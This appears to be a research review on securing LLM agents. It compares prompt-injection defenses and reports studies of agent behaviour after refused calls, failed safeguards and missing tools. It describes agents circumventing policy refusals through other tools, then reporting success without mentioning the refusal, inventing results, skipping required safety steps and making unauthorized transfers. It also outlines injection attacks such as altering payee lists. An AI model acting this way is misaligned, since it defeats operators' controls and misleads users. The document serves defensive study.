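Restricting the agent may also have prevented some useful work. Without an attack, it finished 58% of tasks with the restricted handles and 68% with all of them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, a real drop could easily have failed to reach significance.

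A fooled model doesn't always try everything an attack requires, so Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that did. Restricting the handles stopped 181 (73%) of the script's 248 otherwise successful attacks. This better measures how much protection withholding handles gives against a determined attacker. It is still a best case, because Alhindi chose the handles from AgentDojo's own solution to each task, while a real host has to decide what to grant before it knows the solution.

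A language model could make that decision. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs and found that a tool list written by a model provided much of the available protection. Adding rules about scope and the order of calls reduced attack success by a few more percentage points. Because a replay can't show how an agent would have continued after a block, it gives only a rough idea of how much blocking calls would interfere with the user's task.

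### Progent's rules for each tool

AgentDojo includes a similar defense, in which a model removes the tools that the user's request doesn't appear to need. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found that this defense was less secure than their own system and completed less useful work. Removing a whole tool can make the task impossible, but keeping it lets an attacker choose the arguments it is called with.

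Progent is a policy gate with rules for each tool and its arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes allowing the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy limits posts to that recipient. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent refuses the call because no rule allows it.

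The model that writes the policy could be fooled as well, so Progent checks its proposals. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. If the proposed policy $P'$ only removes permissions,

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

Progent automatically applies proposed updates that only restrict an agent's permissions, but requires approval for any that add permissions. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical constraints, determines whether an update adds permissions, so persuasive text can't disguise an expansion as a restriction. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

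With gpt-4o as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues obtained that figure with every policy expansion approved automatically, a worst case meant to represent a careless user. The approval step therefore wasn't protecting the agent, and the low rate depended on the policy-writing model not proposing dangerous permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same weak point, warning that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

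### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return values for the program to use. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as an instance of the "Dual LLM" pattern. For the request "pay Alice what I owe her for dinner", a simplified plan might be:

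```
bill   = find_email(from="Alice", about="dinner")
amount = extract(bill, "amount owed")
send_money(to=saved_payee("Alice"), amount=amount)
```

The second model performs the `extract` step. This part of CaMeL resembles omission, because the second model can't add lines to the plan. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the mail isn't forwarded, since the plan has no line for that.

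The email can still affect `amount`, so CaMeL relies on denying calls here. The interpreter that runs the program checks each value's origin label before each tool call. A policy could, for example, refuse a payment whose recipient came from an email, or ask the user to confirm an amount that came from one.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

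### Replications of Progent and CaMeL

Two 2026 papers tested Progent and CaMeL on the full set of AgentDojo tasks, and both found that CaMeL stopped more attacks than Progent but finished far fewer tasks. Hempel and colleagues used several agent models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code of both systems. Neither group was neutral, since each paper also presents a competing defense.

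| Test | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Hempel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B | None | 28.3% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% | 70.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
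| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |

Neither paper reproduced Progent's original 1.0%. The agents, policy-writing models and adapters differed, so the gap doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong. But a company installing Progent shouldn't count on matching that figure. In its worst result here, Progent still prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded without a defense.

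It is harder to say how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to finish ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction comparatively modest, but with GPT-4.1, CaMeL finished fewer than half as many of these tasks as the undefended agent. Part of the loss may arise because Hempel and colleagues tested every defense without a person who could approve blocked actions. The type of task also matters, as CaMeL did much better on the office tasks in the comparison by Odersky and colleagues.

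Tasks that unfold as the agent works are harder for both systems. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of such tasks, and Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out when they compared defenses on it because CaMeL fixes its plan at the start. In the benchmark's published results, Progent allowed 1.7% of attacks but finished only 6.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent. Its low attack rate is weak evidence of security, since an agent that can do very little will rarely carry out an attack.

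AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed in advance, while a real attacker can adjust. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere kept revising their attacks against 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

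Progent has held up better under a milder test of this kind. AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo, uses a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds. The rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended gpt-4o-mini agent and 46.8% against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and relies on the model to ignore instructions in it. They succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent. The attacker could see only whether each attempt worked, so someone who knew the policy might do better.

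### Misuse of a tool the task needs

In Alhindi's experiment, every attack that succeeded against the restricted agent used only functions that the user's task required. About half used `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill, so the attacker only had to change the recipient. Withholding `send_money` would have stopped these attacks, but it would also have prevented the agent from paying the bill.

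A gate can check the recipient against an approved list, as ScopeGate does, but the check is reliable only if the agent can't change the list. In Alhindi's payments team, the coordinating agent could edit the bank's list of payees, and the attack changed it. A gate that used the changed list would have approved the next payment to the attacker.

Often nobody has made a list of approved recipients, because the user expects the agent to find the recipient in a document. If the user says "pay this bill", the account number comes from the bill. CaMeL can label the number as coming from an untrusted file, but the label is the same for an honest bill and a forged one. A policy based on that label must either refuse to pay honest bills or allow payment of forged ones.

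Hempel and colleagues measured this trade-off with their defense, KAIROS. It allows actions whose values come from trusted sources and holds doubtful actions while a second language model checks whether they fit the user's request. With KAIROS, a GPT-4.1 agent finished 85.1% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded. When KAIROS refused all doubtful actions, the agent finished only 42.7% of tasks, and the attack success rate barely changed.

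The second model thus recovered much of the work without measurably weakening the defense against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. But 8.8% of AutoDojo's revised attacks succeeded, in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

Siu and colleagues' framework has trouble with the same kind of case. They imagine a user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, and a recipe page that contains an instruction about which of the user's payment cards to charge. They call this a security violation, because only the user should choose the card. But under their combined formula, an agent may follow an instruction from an untrusted source whenever the resulting action serves the user's goal. They accept that ordering the food with that card does, so the order counts as secure. An agent should be able to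 take the amount of flour from the recipe but not the choice of card, and a rule with that effect has to specify permitted sources for each argument of a tool call.

Even that rule would not show whether the request in Alhindi's test was genuine. The email came from the supplier's usual address, as it would if an attacker had taken over the mailbox, and it included a genuine invoice. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and an honest notice could look exactly the same. The payments team needs its tools for editing payees and sending money, and a gate can check only the proposed account number and where it came from. Someone has to check the change with the supplier through another channel, such as a phone number the firm already had on file.

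## What agents do after a refused call

An agent can defeat a refusal without prompt injection, while working for an honest user. Suppose an employee asks an agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. Company policy forbids this, so the gate refuses the call that would move the file. The agent can stop and tell the employee about the policy, or it can take a detour, which means using another tool to produce the refused effect. Lian and colleagues measured how often agents take detours when no attacker is involved.

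### Refusals and faults in the same form

The right response to a failed call depends on why it failed. If the storage system was briefly unavailable, the agent should find another way to deliver the file, because the employee asked for it to be delivered and the policy allows it. But if the call failed because of the policy, delivering the file another way would circumvent the policy.

The model has little information to distinguish a refused call from an ordinary tool error. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three hosts: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. All three send the model a refusal in the same form as an ordinary error, and only the wording differs. Gemini CLI records internally that a policy caused the failure but doesn't pass that record to the model. For MCP tools, the Agents SDK also leaves out the flag that marks a result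 as an error.

Error messages often also contain advice. Guidance for tool developers recommends suggesting a next step in the message, such as another tool to use, which helps agents recover from faults. Lian and colleagues examined the 99 most downloaded MCP servers on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. At least 26 return recovery hints when a call fails, and three of those include a suggestion of another route in a refusal or access error.

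People who write policies put hints in refusal messages too. Of 403 distinct refusal messages in public Gemini CLI policy files, at least 62 point the agent to another way to continue. Most of these hints are harmless, such as a suggestion to edit a template instead of a file of secrets, but some accompany security rules. Whether a hint lets the agent achieve the effect the refusal was meant to prevent depends on what else the policy and the sandbox cover. The coverage is often narrow, since 437 of the 468 rules for shell commands in the same files match only a command's opening words or a text pattern.

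Some benchmarks reward agents for working around a failed call. According to Lian and colleagues, Bench2Robust gives credit to an agent that switches to an equivalent tool when it meets a persistent access error.

### 43 scenarios and two variables

Lian and colleagues built 43 scenarios about files, email and calendars, payments, cloud services, software deployment, and customer and employee records. In each one, the agent has a user's request and up to four tools. Its first call fails, and a second tool could produce the same effect with the same scope, such as sending the same file to the same recipient.

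They varied the reason for the failure, which was a policy refusal, a technical fault or no stated reason. They also varied what the agent could see afterwards:

- no second tool;
- a second tool, with nothing pointing to it;
- a second tool, with a hint about it in the result of an unrelated tool;
- a second tool, with the hint in the failure message itself.

The hint was the same neutral sentence after a refusal as after a fault: if the first tool was unavailable, the second could do the job. Refusals also included a field that gave the agents clear notice that the host's policy was the source.

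The two variables give 12 combinations. With five trials of each combination in 43 scenarios, a full set came to 2,580 runs per model. Eight models completed the set and a ninth completed 2,416 runs, for a total of 23,056. The conversation up to the failure was fixed, and the agent could then take up to six steps. A script counted a switch whenever the agent called the second tool with arguments that would produce the effect. Two rates summarize each model:

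$$\text{detour rate} = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{refusal}), \qquad \text{recovery rate} = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{fault}).$$

A good agent has a detour rate near zero and a high recovery rate. The table shows both rates, in percent, for the 35 scenarios with everyday requests when the hint is in the failure message.

| Model | Detours, no hint | Recovery, no hint | Detours, with hint | Recovery, with hint |
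|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29 | 38 | 100 | 99 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 30 | 67 | 88 | 95 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22 | 50 | 86 | 99 |
| gpt-5-nano | 15 | 65 | 77 | 97 |
| gpt-6-luna | 19 | 53 | 75 | 94 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3 | 17 | 72 | 95 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4 | 21 | 46 | 84 |
| kimi-k3 | 18 | 55 | 17 | 62 |
| deepseek-flash | 6 | 27 | 3 | 43 |

### Without a hint

All nine models switched tools less often after a refusal than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points. The stated reason therefore restrains them, though some still found the second tool on their own in up to 30% of refusals.

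When the failure message gave no reason, every model switched about as often as after a fault. Agents carry on by default, and the wording of a refusal holds them back. A host that disguised its refusals as generic failures to reveal less about its policy would probably see agents switch more often.

CLI Agent Harness had warned that a refusal leads an agent to look for another way to do the same damage. These results count against a strong version of that warning, because agents looked for another way less often after a refusal than after a fault. They don't settle whether a refusal is worse than a missing tool, a question other studies test. When Lian and colleagues left out the second tool, no agent produced the effect, but no other tool in those scenarios could have produced it.

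### With a hint

One sentence of advice raised the detour rate of each of seven models by at least 42 percentage points, to between 46% and 100%. With that advice, gpt-4o-mini no longer treated refusals differently from faults.

The hint had almost no effect on the detour rates of kimi-k3 and deepseek-flash, but both models recovered from fewer faults than the other seven. In 90% of runs where a refusal came with a hint, deepseek-flash replied to the user in text instead of calling another tool. None of the nine models combined a low detour rate with a high recovery rate, so a company couldn't have solved the problem just by choosing a different one.

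Persuasive wording did not cause the detours. In a further test with four models, Lian and colleagues put the hint in an unrelated tool's result and varied its phrasing. A direct recommendation to call the second tool changed detour rates by at most five percentage points compared with the neutral sentence. A message that only named the tool as related, which a filter for pushy language would miss, still led to detours in 76% of gpt-6-luna's runs and 59% of gpt-4o-mini's.

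Four models also ran the scenarios from the start, planning every call themselves, and still took detours, so the fixed conversation history was not the cause either. Among runs that reached the refusal, detour rates with a hint were 91% for gpt-4o-mini, 77% for gpt-6-luna, 55% for gpt-5.4-nano and 13% for deepseek-flash. Hints in the results of unrelated tools mattered less here because agents rarely called an unrelated tool after a refusal. gpt-6-luna did not see such a hint in any of 102 refusal runs.

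### Severe and improper requests

When the refusal included the hint, agents were no less likely to take detours if the action could do more harm. Lian and colleagues rated 24 of the 43 scenarios as high-risk, including the export of all customer records and the removal of multi-factor authentication from an account. With the hint, the nine models together took detours in 62% of high-risk runs, 60% of medium-risk runs and 48% of low-risk runs. The low-risk figure rests on only three scenarios, but the other two categories are large enough to support the conclusion. Without a hint, the high-risk rate was 20%.

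In eight scenarios, the user's purpose was plainly improper, which gave the agent a second reason to stop. In one, a user asked the agent to delete the log of their own access. When the refusal included a hint, the six OpenAI models still took detours in 40% to 80% of runs across these eight scenarios, while kimi-k3 and deepseek-flash did so in at most 15%.

These rates describe low-cost models with simulated tools. Lian and colleagues also turned off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it acts, for gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-6-luna and deepseek-flash. A stronger model that reasoned about the refusal first might behave better. But the results give no reason to assume that newer models will, since gpt-6-luna, the newest of the six OpenAI models, had a higher detour rate than gpt-5.6-luna. The general problem also occurs in more capable models. Anthropic's *Investigating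 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions that nobody intended, including some that went around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

### Rules about a tool and rules about an effect

Lian and colleagues repeated the vendor-folder case with real software. They connected the OpenAI Agents SDK to the official MCP file server, gave it a folder of invented customer records, and checked the disk after each run to see where the file had gone. Three models made ten runs in each condition.

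A tool-scoped version of the policy refused only calls to the tool for moving files into the vendor's folder. gpt-4o-mini tried that tool every time. When the refusal included no hint, the model stopped in all ten runs and told the user that company policy forbade the move. With a hint, the file ended up in the vendor's folder in nine of ten runs.

In each of those nine runs, the agent used a third tool instead of the one the hint named. The policy covered neither tool, so blocking every tool mentioned in a hint would not have stopped the agent. Each time, it told the user that the task had succeeded and did not mention the refusal, so neither the user nor an operator who looked only for executed violations would have noticed anything wrong.

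In most runs, the other two models never received a refusal. Under the tool-scoped policy, with 20 runs each, gpt-5.4-nano used an uncovered tool from the start in 15 runs and gpt-6-luna in 6. In another 10 runs, gpt-6-luna declined after reading a note in the folder that explained who collected its contents. In the 9 runs where one of these models received a refusal, it left the file where it was. Most of the failures with these two models came from a gap in the rule, not from how agents react to a refusal. Removing the move tool from the list would have left the same gap.

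The other, effect-scoped version of the policy refused every tool that could write to the vendor's folder, and no customer file reached the folder in any of the 60 refusal runs. When a storage fault caused the failure and no policy applied, the agents still completed the task in 70% to 100% of runs.

After a refusal with a hint, gpt-4o-mini tried another tool in all ten runs, compared with none of ten without the hint. gpt-5.4-nano made a direct attempt with another tool in 12 of its 20 runs and gpt-6-luna in 8 of its 20. The agents had not become more obedient, but the gate refused all these attempts because its list of tools that could write files was complete. A complete list is feasible for a server with a handful of file tools. For an agent with a command line, the operating system would have to enforce the rule. Taking away the agent's permission to write to that folder would have the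 same result by withholding access.

### Removing hints and remembering refusals

A host may not be able to list every route to an effect in advance. Lian and colleagues propose that once it refuses an effect, the refusal should apply to that effect for the rest of the session. Let $D_t$ be the set of effects the host has refused up to step $t$, and $e(q)$ the set of effects that a call $q$ would produce. The host then runs a later call only if

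$$e(q) \cap D_t = \varnothing.$$

They tested this refusal memory and several other remedies on four of the models, in 11,352 further runs. In every run, the original failure message included a hint. The table shows the detour rate for the high-risk scenarios and the recovery rate for the everyday ones, pooled across the four models.

| What the host does | High-risk detours | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
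| Nothing | 63% | 83% |
| Adds a system-prompt rule against detours | 39% | 71% |
| Adds the same rule, with permission to recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
| Labels the refusal and its scope more clearly | 44% | 77% |
| Has a guard model review each later call | 7% | 9% |
| Removes hints from all failures | 18% | 34% |
| Removes hints from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| Remembers refused effects | 0% | 81% |
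| Removes hints from refusals and remembers refused effects | 0% | 82% |

Removing hints only from refusals eliminated most detours and had almost no downside. The remaining 18% matches the rate at which these models found the second tool without any hint. The host can remove the hints without interpreting the message, because it knows whether it has refused the call or is passing on a fault. But when a tool or an outside service makes the decision and writes its own refusal, the host may not be able to tell that text from a fault. In those cases the tool's developer has to leave the hint out.

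Written rules helped some models much more than others. A rule in the system prompt that forbade detours reduced gpt-6-luna's high-risk rate from 72% to 17%, but gpt-4o-mini still took a detour in 85% of runs. Clearer labels had little effect on gpt-4o-mini either, even though they stated that the refusal applied to producing the same effect with any tool for the rest of the session.

The guard stopped most detours, but it did so by blocking nearly every call it reviewed. It blocked 90% of calls after a refusal and 88% after a fault, even though its instructions allowed switching after a fault. The guard was gpt-4o-mini, which had also failed to separate refusals from faults when it acted as the agent. A stronger guard might do better, but this test can't show by how much.

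### Why the memory scored zero

The zero follows from how Lian and colleagues built the experiment. Each scenario has a test that decides whether a call would produce the forbidden effect. The script used this test to count detours, and the memory used it to recognize them, so the host refused every call that would have counted as a detour.

The recovery rate was almost as predictable. In a run with a technical fault, the host has refused nothing, so the memory is empty and can't block a call. This is why Lian and colleagues report no calls blocked by the memory in 516 fault runs. The hint also stays in place, and the difference between recovery rates of 82% and 83% is chance variation.

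The memory blocked a later call in 61% of refusal runs when the host left hints in its refusals, and in 15% when the host removed them. These rates matter because a real memory would make mistakes. If it missed one attempt in five, and agents made one attempt per run, detours would succeed in about 12% of refusal runs with hints and 3% without them.

A real memory could also block too much. Suppose the host refuses to put the customer list in the vendor's folder, and the employee then asks the agent to put a product catalogue there. The host should allow this, but it would refuse if its memory recorded only the folder. The experiment doesn't test this, since each run contains only one request and one failure.

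*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier design that shows how a host might recognize a call's effects without a ready-made test. A security gateway translates each call into a description of the power it uses and the target it acts on, so that a shell command and a built-in tool can count as the same action. The gateway records the actions refused during a session and compares new calls with them. It handles exact repeats with fixed rules. If a call by another tool might be equivalent to a refused action, a second model investigates it using read-only tools.

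That investigation relies on judgment, so ClawSentry can't offer the guarantee in the formula. In tests on malicious skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install), attacks succeeded in 9% to 15% of cases with the gateway and 34% to 50% without it. The gateway also inspected the packages before use and reviewed ordinary calls, so the memory accounts for only part of the reduction, and these figures don't show how much.

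### Retrying and making up results

Besides taking detours, an agent may respond to a refusal by inventing results or repeating the request. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from an online service, and ran each with two sizes of the open model Qwen3. When the service refused access, the agent reported the problem to the user in only 7 of 12 runs. In the other five, it had no data but wrote a results file anyway, with invented contents. It also kept asking for access, averaging 7.7 requests per run with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger one.

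Woo and colleagues then changed how the refusal reached the model. They left the failed call in the conversation and added a note after it, where a user's next message would appear. In the note, they repeated the error and told the model that retrying wouldn't help and that it should inform the user. In all 12 runs, the agent made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file.

The note added an instruction and also appeared in a new position, so these 12 runs can't separate the effects of the two. A larger set of controlled tests used identical notes and varied only what surrounded them. After errors that retrying couldn't fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases when the conversation was left unchanged. It stopped in 2% when the host deleted the failed call and attached the note to the earlier request. When the host kept the failed call and put the note after it, the model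 stopped every time. Deleting refused calls from the conversation may therefore cause unwanted retries, although this failure was specific to Llama models.

Lian and colleagues made a tempting second tool available when a call was refused, but none of these tests did. They show that a well-placed message can make a model stop when it has no such alternative.

### When the failed call is a safety step

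An agent can also cause harm by recovering from an ordinary fault if the tool that failed was a safeguard. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. The scanner fails, but the upload tool still works, and the agent uploads the report unscanned. The user gets the upload they asked for, and no gate has refused a call.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks in which a written procedure required a safeguard. The agent had to keep a copy of a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. Some runs had no fault, some had faults at random points, and some had faults aimed at the safeguard. The researchers judged the outcome from the files, uploads and queries, not from what the agent reported.

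After a targeted fault, the agent continued without the safeguard in 41 of 249 runs. After random faults it did so in 9 of 247, partly because random faults hit the safeguard less often. The agent finished the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a company that measured only completed work would have counted those 39 runs as successes.

Agents skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs even when there was no fault, so faults were not the main reason that safeguards were missing. Models differed greatly in how closely they followed the written procedure. GPT-4.1 mini acted without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a targeted fault, which left few runs where a failed safeguard could lead it to drop protection. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguard in all 36 of its runs.

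More precise error messages made little difference. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped the safeguard after a fault in 30% of runs when the error message reported that the safeguard had failed, and in 34% when it reported the status as unknown. In 68 runs, the agent still planned to continue even though it had a verified, signed confirmation from the host that the protection was not in place.

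Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches the safeguard to the effect. The host keeps a list of conditions for each sensitive action and its own evidence of which ones hold. If $O(a, s)$ is the set of conditions for action $a$ in state $s$, the host allows the action only if

$$\{\,o \in O(a, s) : \text{the host has no valid evidence for } o\,\} = \varnothing.$$

For an upload, the evidence must show that this exact version of the file passed a scan and that the authorization covers this destination. The agent may switch to a different scanner or upload tool, but every upload tool has to pass the same check. If the agent edits the file after the scan, the evidence no longer applies. The host checks again at the moment of the upload, in case someone has withdrawn the authorization.

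In a comparison of 864 runs, agents lost a safeguard 97 times without ARGUS and never with it. As with the refusal memory, a correct gate on every route guarantees that no safeguard is lost. It does not guarantee how many tasks agents finish, which depended on the information in the refusal. When the safeguard was failing and the host gave only a generic refusal, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. It finished 21 of 33 when the host also explained which condition was missing and how to meet it. With the same explanation, DeepSeek Flash went from finishing 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35. The agents were offered the same tools with both kinds of refusal.

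This is compatible with Lian and colleagues' advice to keep recovery hints out of refusals, because the two papers deal with different kinds of rule. The customer list must not reach the vendor at all, so any advice on how to continue brings the agent closer to breaking the rule. Advice to scan the report leads to a permitted action, since the report may be uploaded once it has passed a scan. ARGUS also checks the upload whether or not the agent follows the advice, whereas no further check backed up the tool-scoped policy in the vendor-folder test.

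A host that uses a refusal memory also has to distinguish between the two kinds of rule. If it refused an unscanned upload and recorded only "upload this report" as forbidden, it would still refuse the upload after a successful scan. The host has to record the missing condition and clear the entry when the agent meets it.

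## What agents do when a tool is missing

After a refusal, an agent has a message to react to. If a tool is missing, it may have to notice the gap by itself. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund. The agent can read orders and pay suppliers, but the shop has left the refund tool off its list. The agent can respond in four ways:

- It can stop and tell the customer that it has no way to issue refunds.
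- It can continue in vain, for example by searching the order records for a refund option.
- It can invent a result and tell the customer that the money is on its way.
- It can take a detour and send the customer money with the tool for paying suppliers.

When a shop withholds its refund tool, an agent gets around the ban only if it finds another way to issue a refund. An agent that keeps trying without success wastes time and money, and one that invents a result misleads the customer, but neither issues a refund. A benchmark that reports only how often agents fail to stop therefore doesn't show how often they get around a restriction.

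### Tasks that lost their necessary tools

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice that a task has become impossible. They began with 2,327 tasks from four public benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools, and had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt them. They treated a tool as critical if every successful run of the task had used it. If $S_j$ is the set of tools in model $j$'s successful run and $T$ is the full list, the critical tools $C$ and the reduced list $T'$ are

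$$C = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3, \qquad T' = T \setminus C.$$

They kept only the tasks that all three models had completed with critical tools in common, which left 1,036.

A tool that three models all chose might still have a substitute. Two annotators therefore examined 283 of the reduced tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. Eight of the other 15 still had a tool that could do the same job. One of these, for instance, had lost its dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

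Nine models then attempted the reduced tasks. They were instructed to decide first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing, without filling the gap from their own knowledge or with unrelated tools. Cheng and colleagues measured the false-continue rate, which is the share of impossible tasks in which a model did not stop. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Most models did worst on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued in 99.1% of tasks. Models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped.

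### What counts as continuing

A text-only reply counted as a false continue unless it contained "STOP" or an equivalent statement. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study, falsely continued in 44.7% of tasks with reasoning on and 40.0% with it off. With reasoning, it tended to add advice, such as outside services the user could try. Without reasoning, it was more likely to reply briefly that it had no such tool. A user who received the longer reply may have been no worse off. For two smaller Qwen models, reasoning instead lowered each one's rate by 14.6 percentage points.

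Other runs counted as continuing because the model gave an answer. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 runs they had classed as successful despite the missing tools, and in 91 of them the model had answered without calling any required tool. They suspect the models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks, though a model might also have worked out easy answers unaided. The study can't show how often such answers were right. For every model on every benchmark, the reported number of successes equals the number of false continues, so every run that didn't stop seems to have been counted as a success.

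The rates are even weaker evidence about detours, because nearly all the tasks were impossible with the remaining tools and the agents had almost no detours to take. The runs in which Lian and colleagues left out the second tool have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can find new tools might get around a missing one.

### Planning before acting

Cheng and colleagues also divided the work between two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies the tools it needs, and an executor then carries out the plan. They report that this reduced the average false-continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. In their detailed results, however, those figures are not averages over several models. They match DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone and DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out plans by GPT-5.5, which was already much better at stopping. It is fairer to compare each planner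 with the same model working alone:

| Model | False-continue rate alone | False-continue rate as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

The ranges cover different executors. All four models stopped more often as planners, perhaps because a planner has to work out what a task requires before the executor calls a tool. But the researchers ran the two-model systems only on impossible tasks. A planner that rejected every task would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show how many possible tasks these planners would have abandoned. Qwen3.5-122B's very low rate could reflect good judgment or a general readiness to stop.

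### The same task with and without the tool

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each model two versions of every task. In the first, the agent should act, and in the second, a single change gives it a reason not to. The benchmark has 263 pairs and covers eight such reasons, including ambiguous requests and conflicting evidence. In 34 pairs, the instruction stays the same but a necessary tool is missing and has no substitute. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

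Of the eight reasons to stop, a missing tool was the easiest for models to handle. Seventeen models passed 67% of these pairs on average, compared with 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% and GPT-4o 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always stopped when a tool was missing from a task they had completed with all its tools.

Three models appear in both studies, and the results broadly agree. In the study by Liu and colleagues, among pairs where the model had completed the possible version, GPT-OSS-120B stopped correctly in 81.7%, GPT-5.5 in 77.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 57.2%. Cheng and colleagues found stopping rates of 75.7%, 76.5% and 45.4%. The studies used different tasks and scoring, and Liu and colleagues used system prompts meant to favor neither outcome, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lower rates are unlikely to come from the wording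 of one test.

Newer models did not reliably do better. DeepSeek V3.2 stopped in 85.5% of such pairs, well above its successor V4 Pro. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 85.7% for GPT-5, 46.4% for GPT-5.1, 87.5% for GPT-5.4 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are larger.

Liu and colleagues checked both what the agent did and what it told the user. Across all eight reasons, agents correctly declined in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 17.8%, they did not take the action but never said so, which leaves the user waiting for something that won't happen. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objection. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't, or gave the answer while claiming to decline.

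A missing tool can also make an agent more dangerous if the tool was a safeguard. In one of the pairs, the agent has to verify that resources are available before it requests them. The second version removes the verification tool but keeps the submission tool. In other runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verifier was missing but still made unauthorized transfers of $500. This resembles what Ma and colleagues found when a safeguard failed during a task. Before an operator removes tools, someone has to check whether any remaining action depends on them.

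### When agents invent results

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied tools that were present but stopped working properly. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Each task had another route to the right answer. They checked each final answer against a known correct one and classified it as correct, invented or an honest report of failure. Answers with no result also counted as honest failures.

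Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents invented a result in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 did so least often, in 5.5% of its runs, and Llama-3.1-8B most often, in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but invented results in 19.0% of runs. What the tool returned mattered more than which model was using it:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
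|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| A "permission denied" error | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| A demand for a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| A "not found" error | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |

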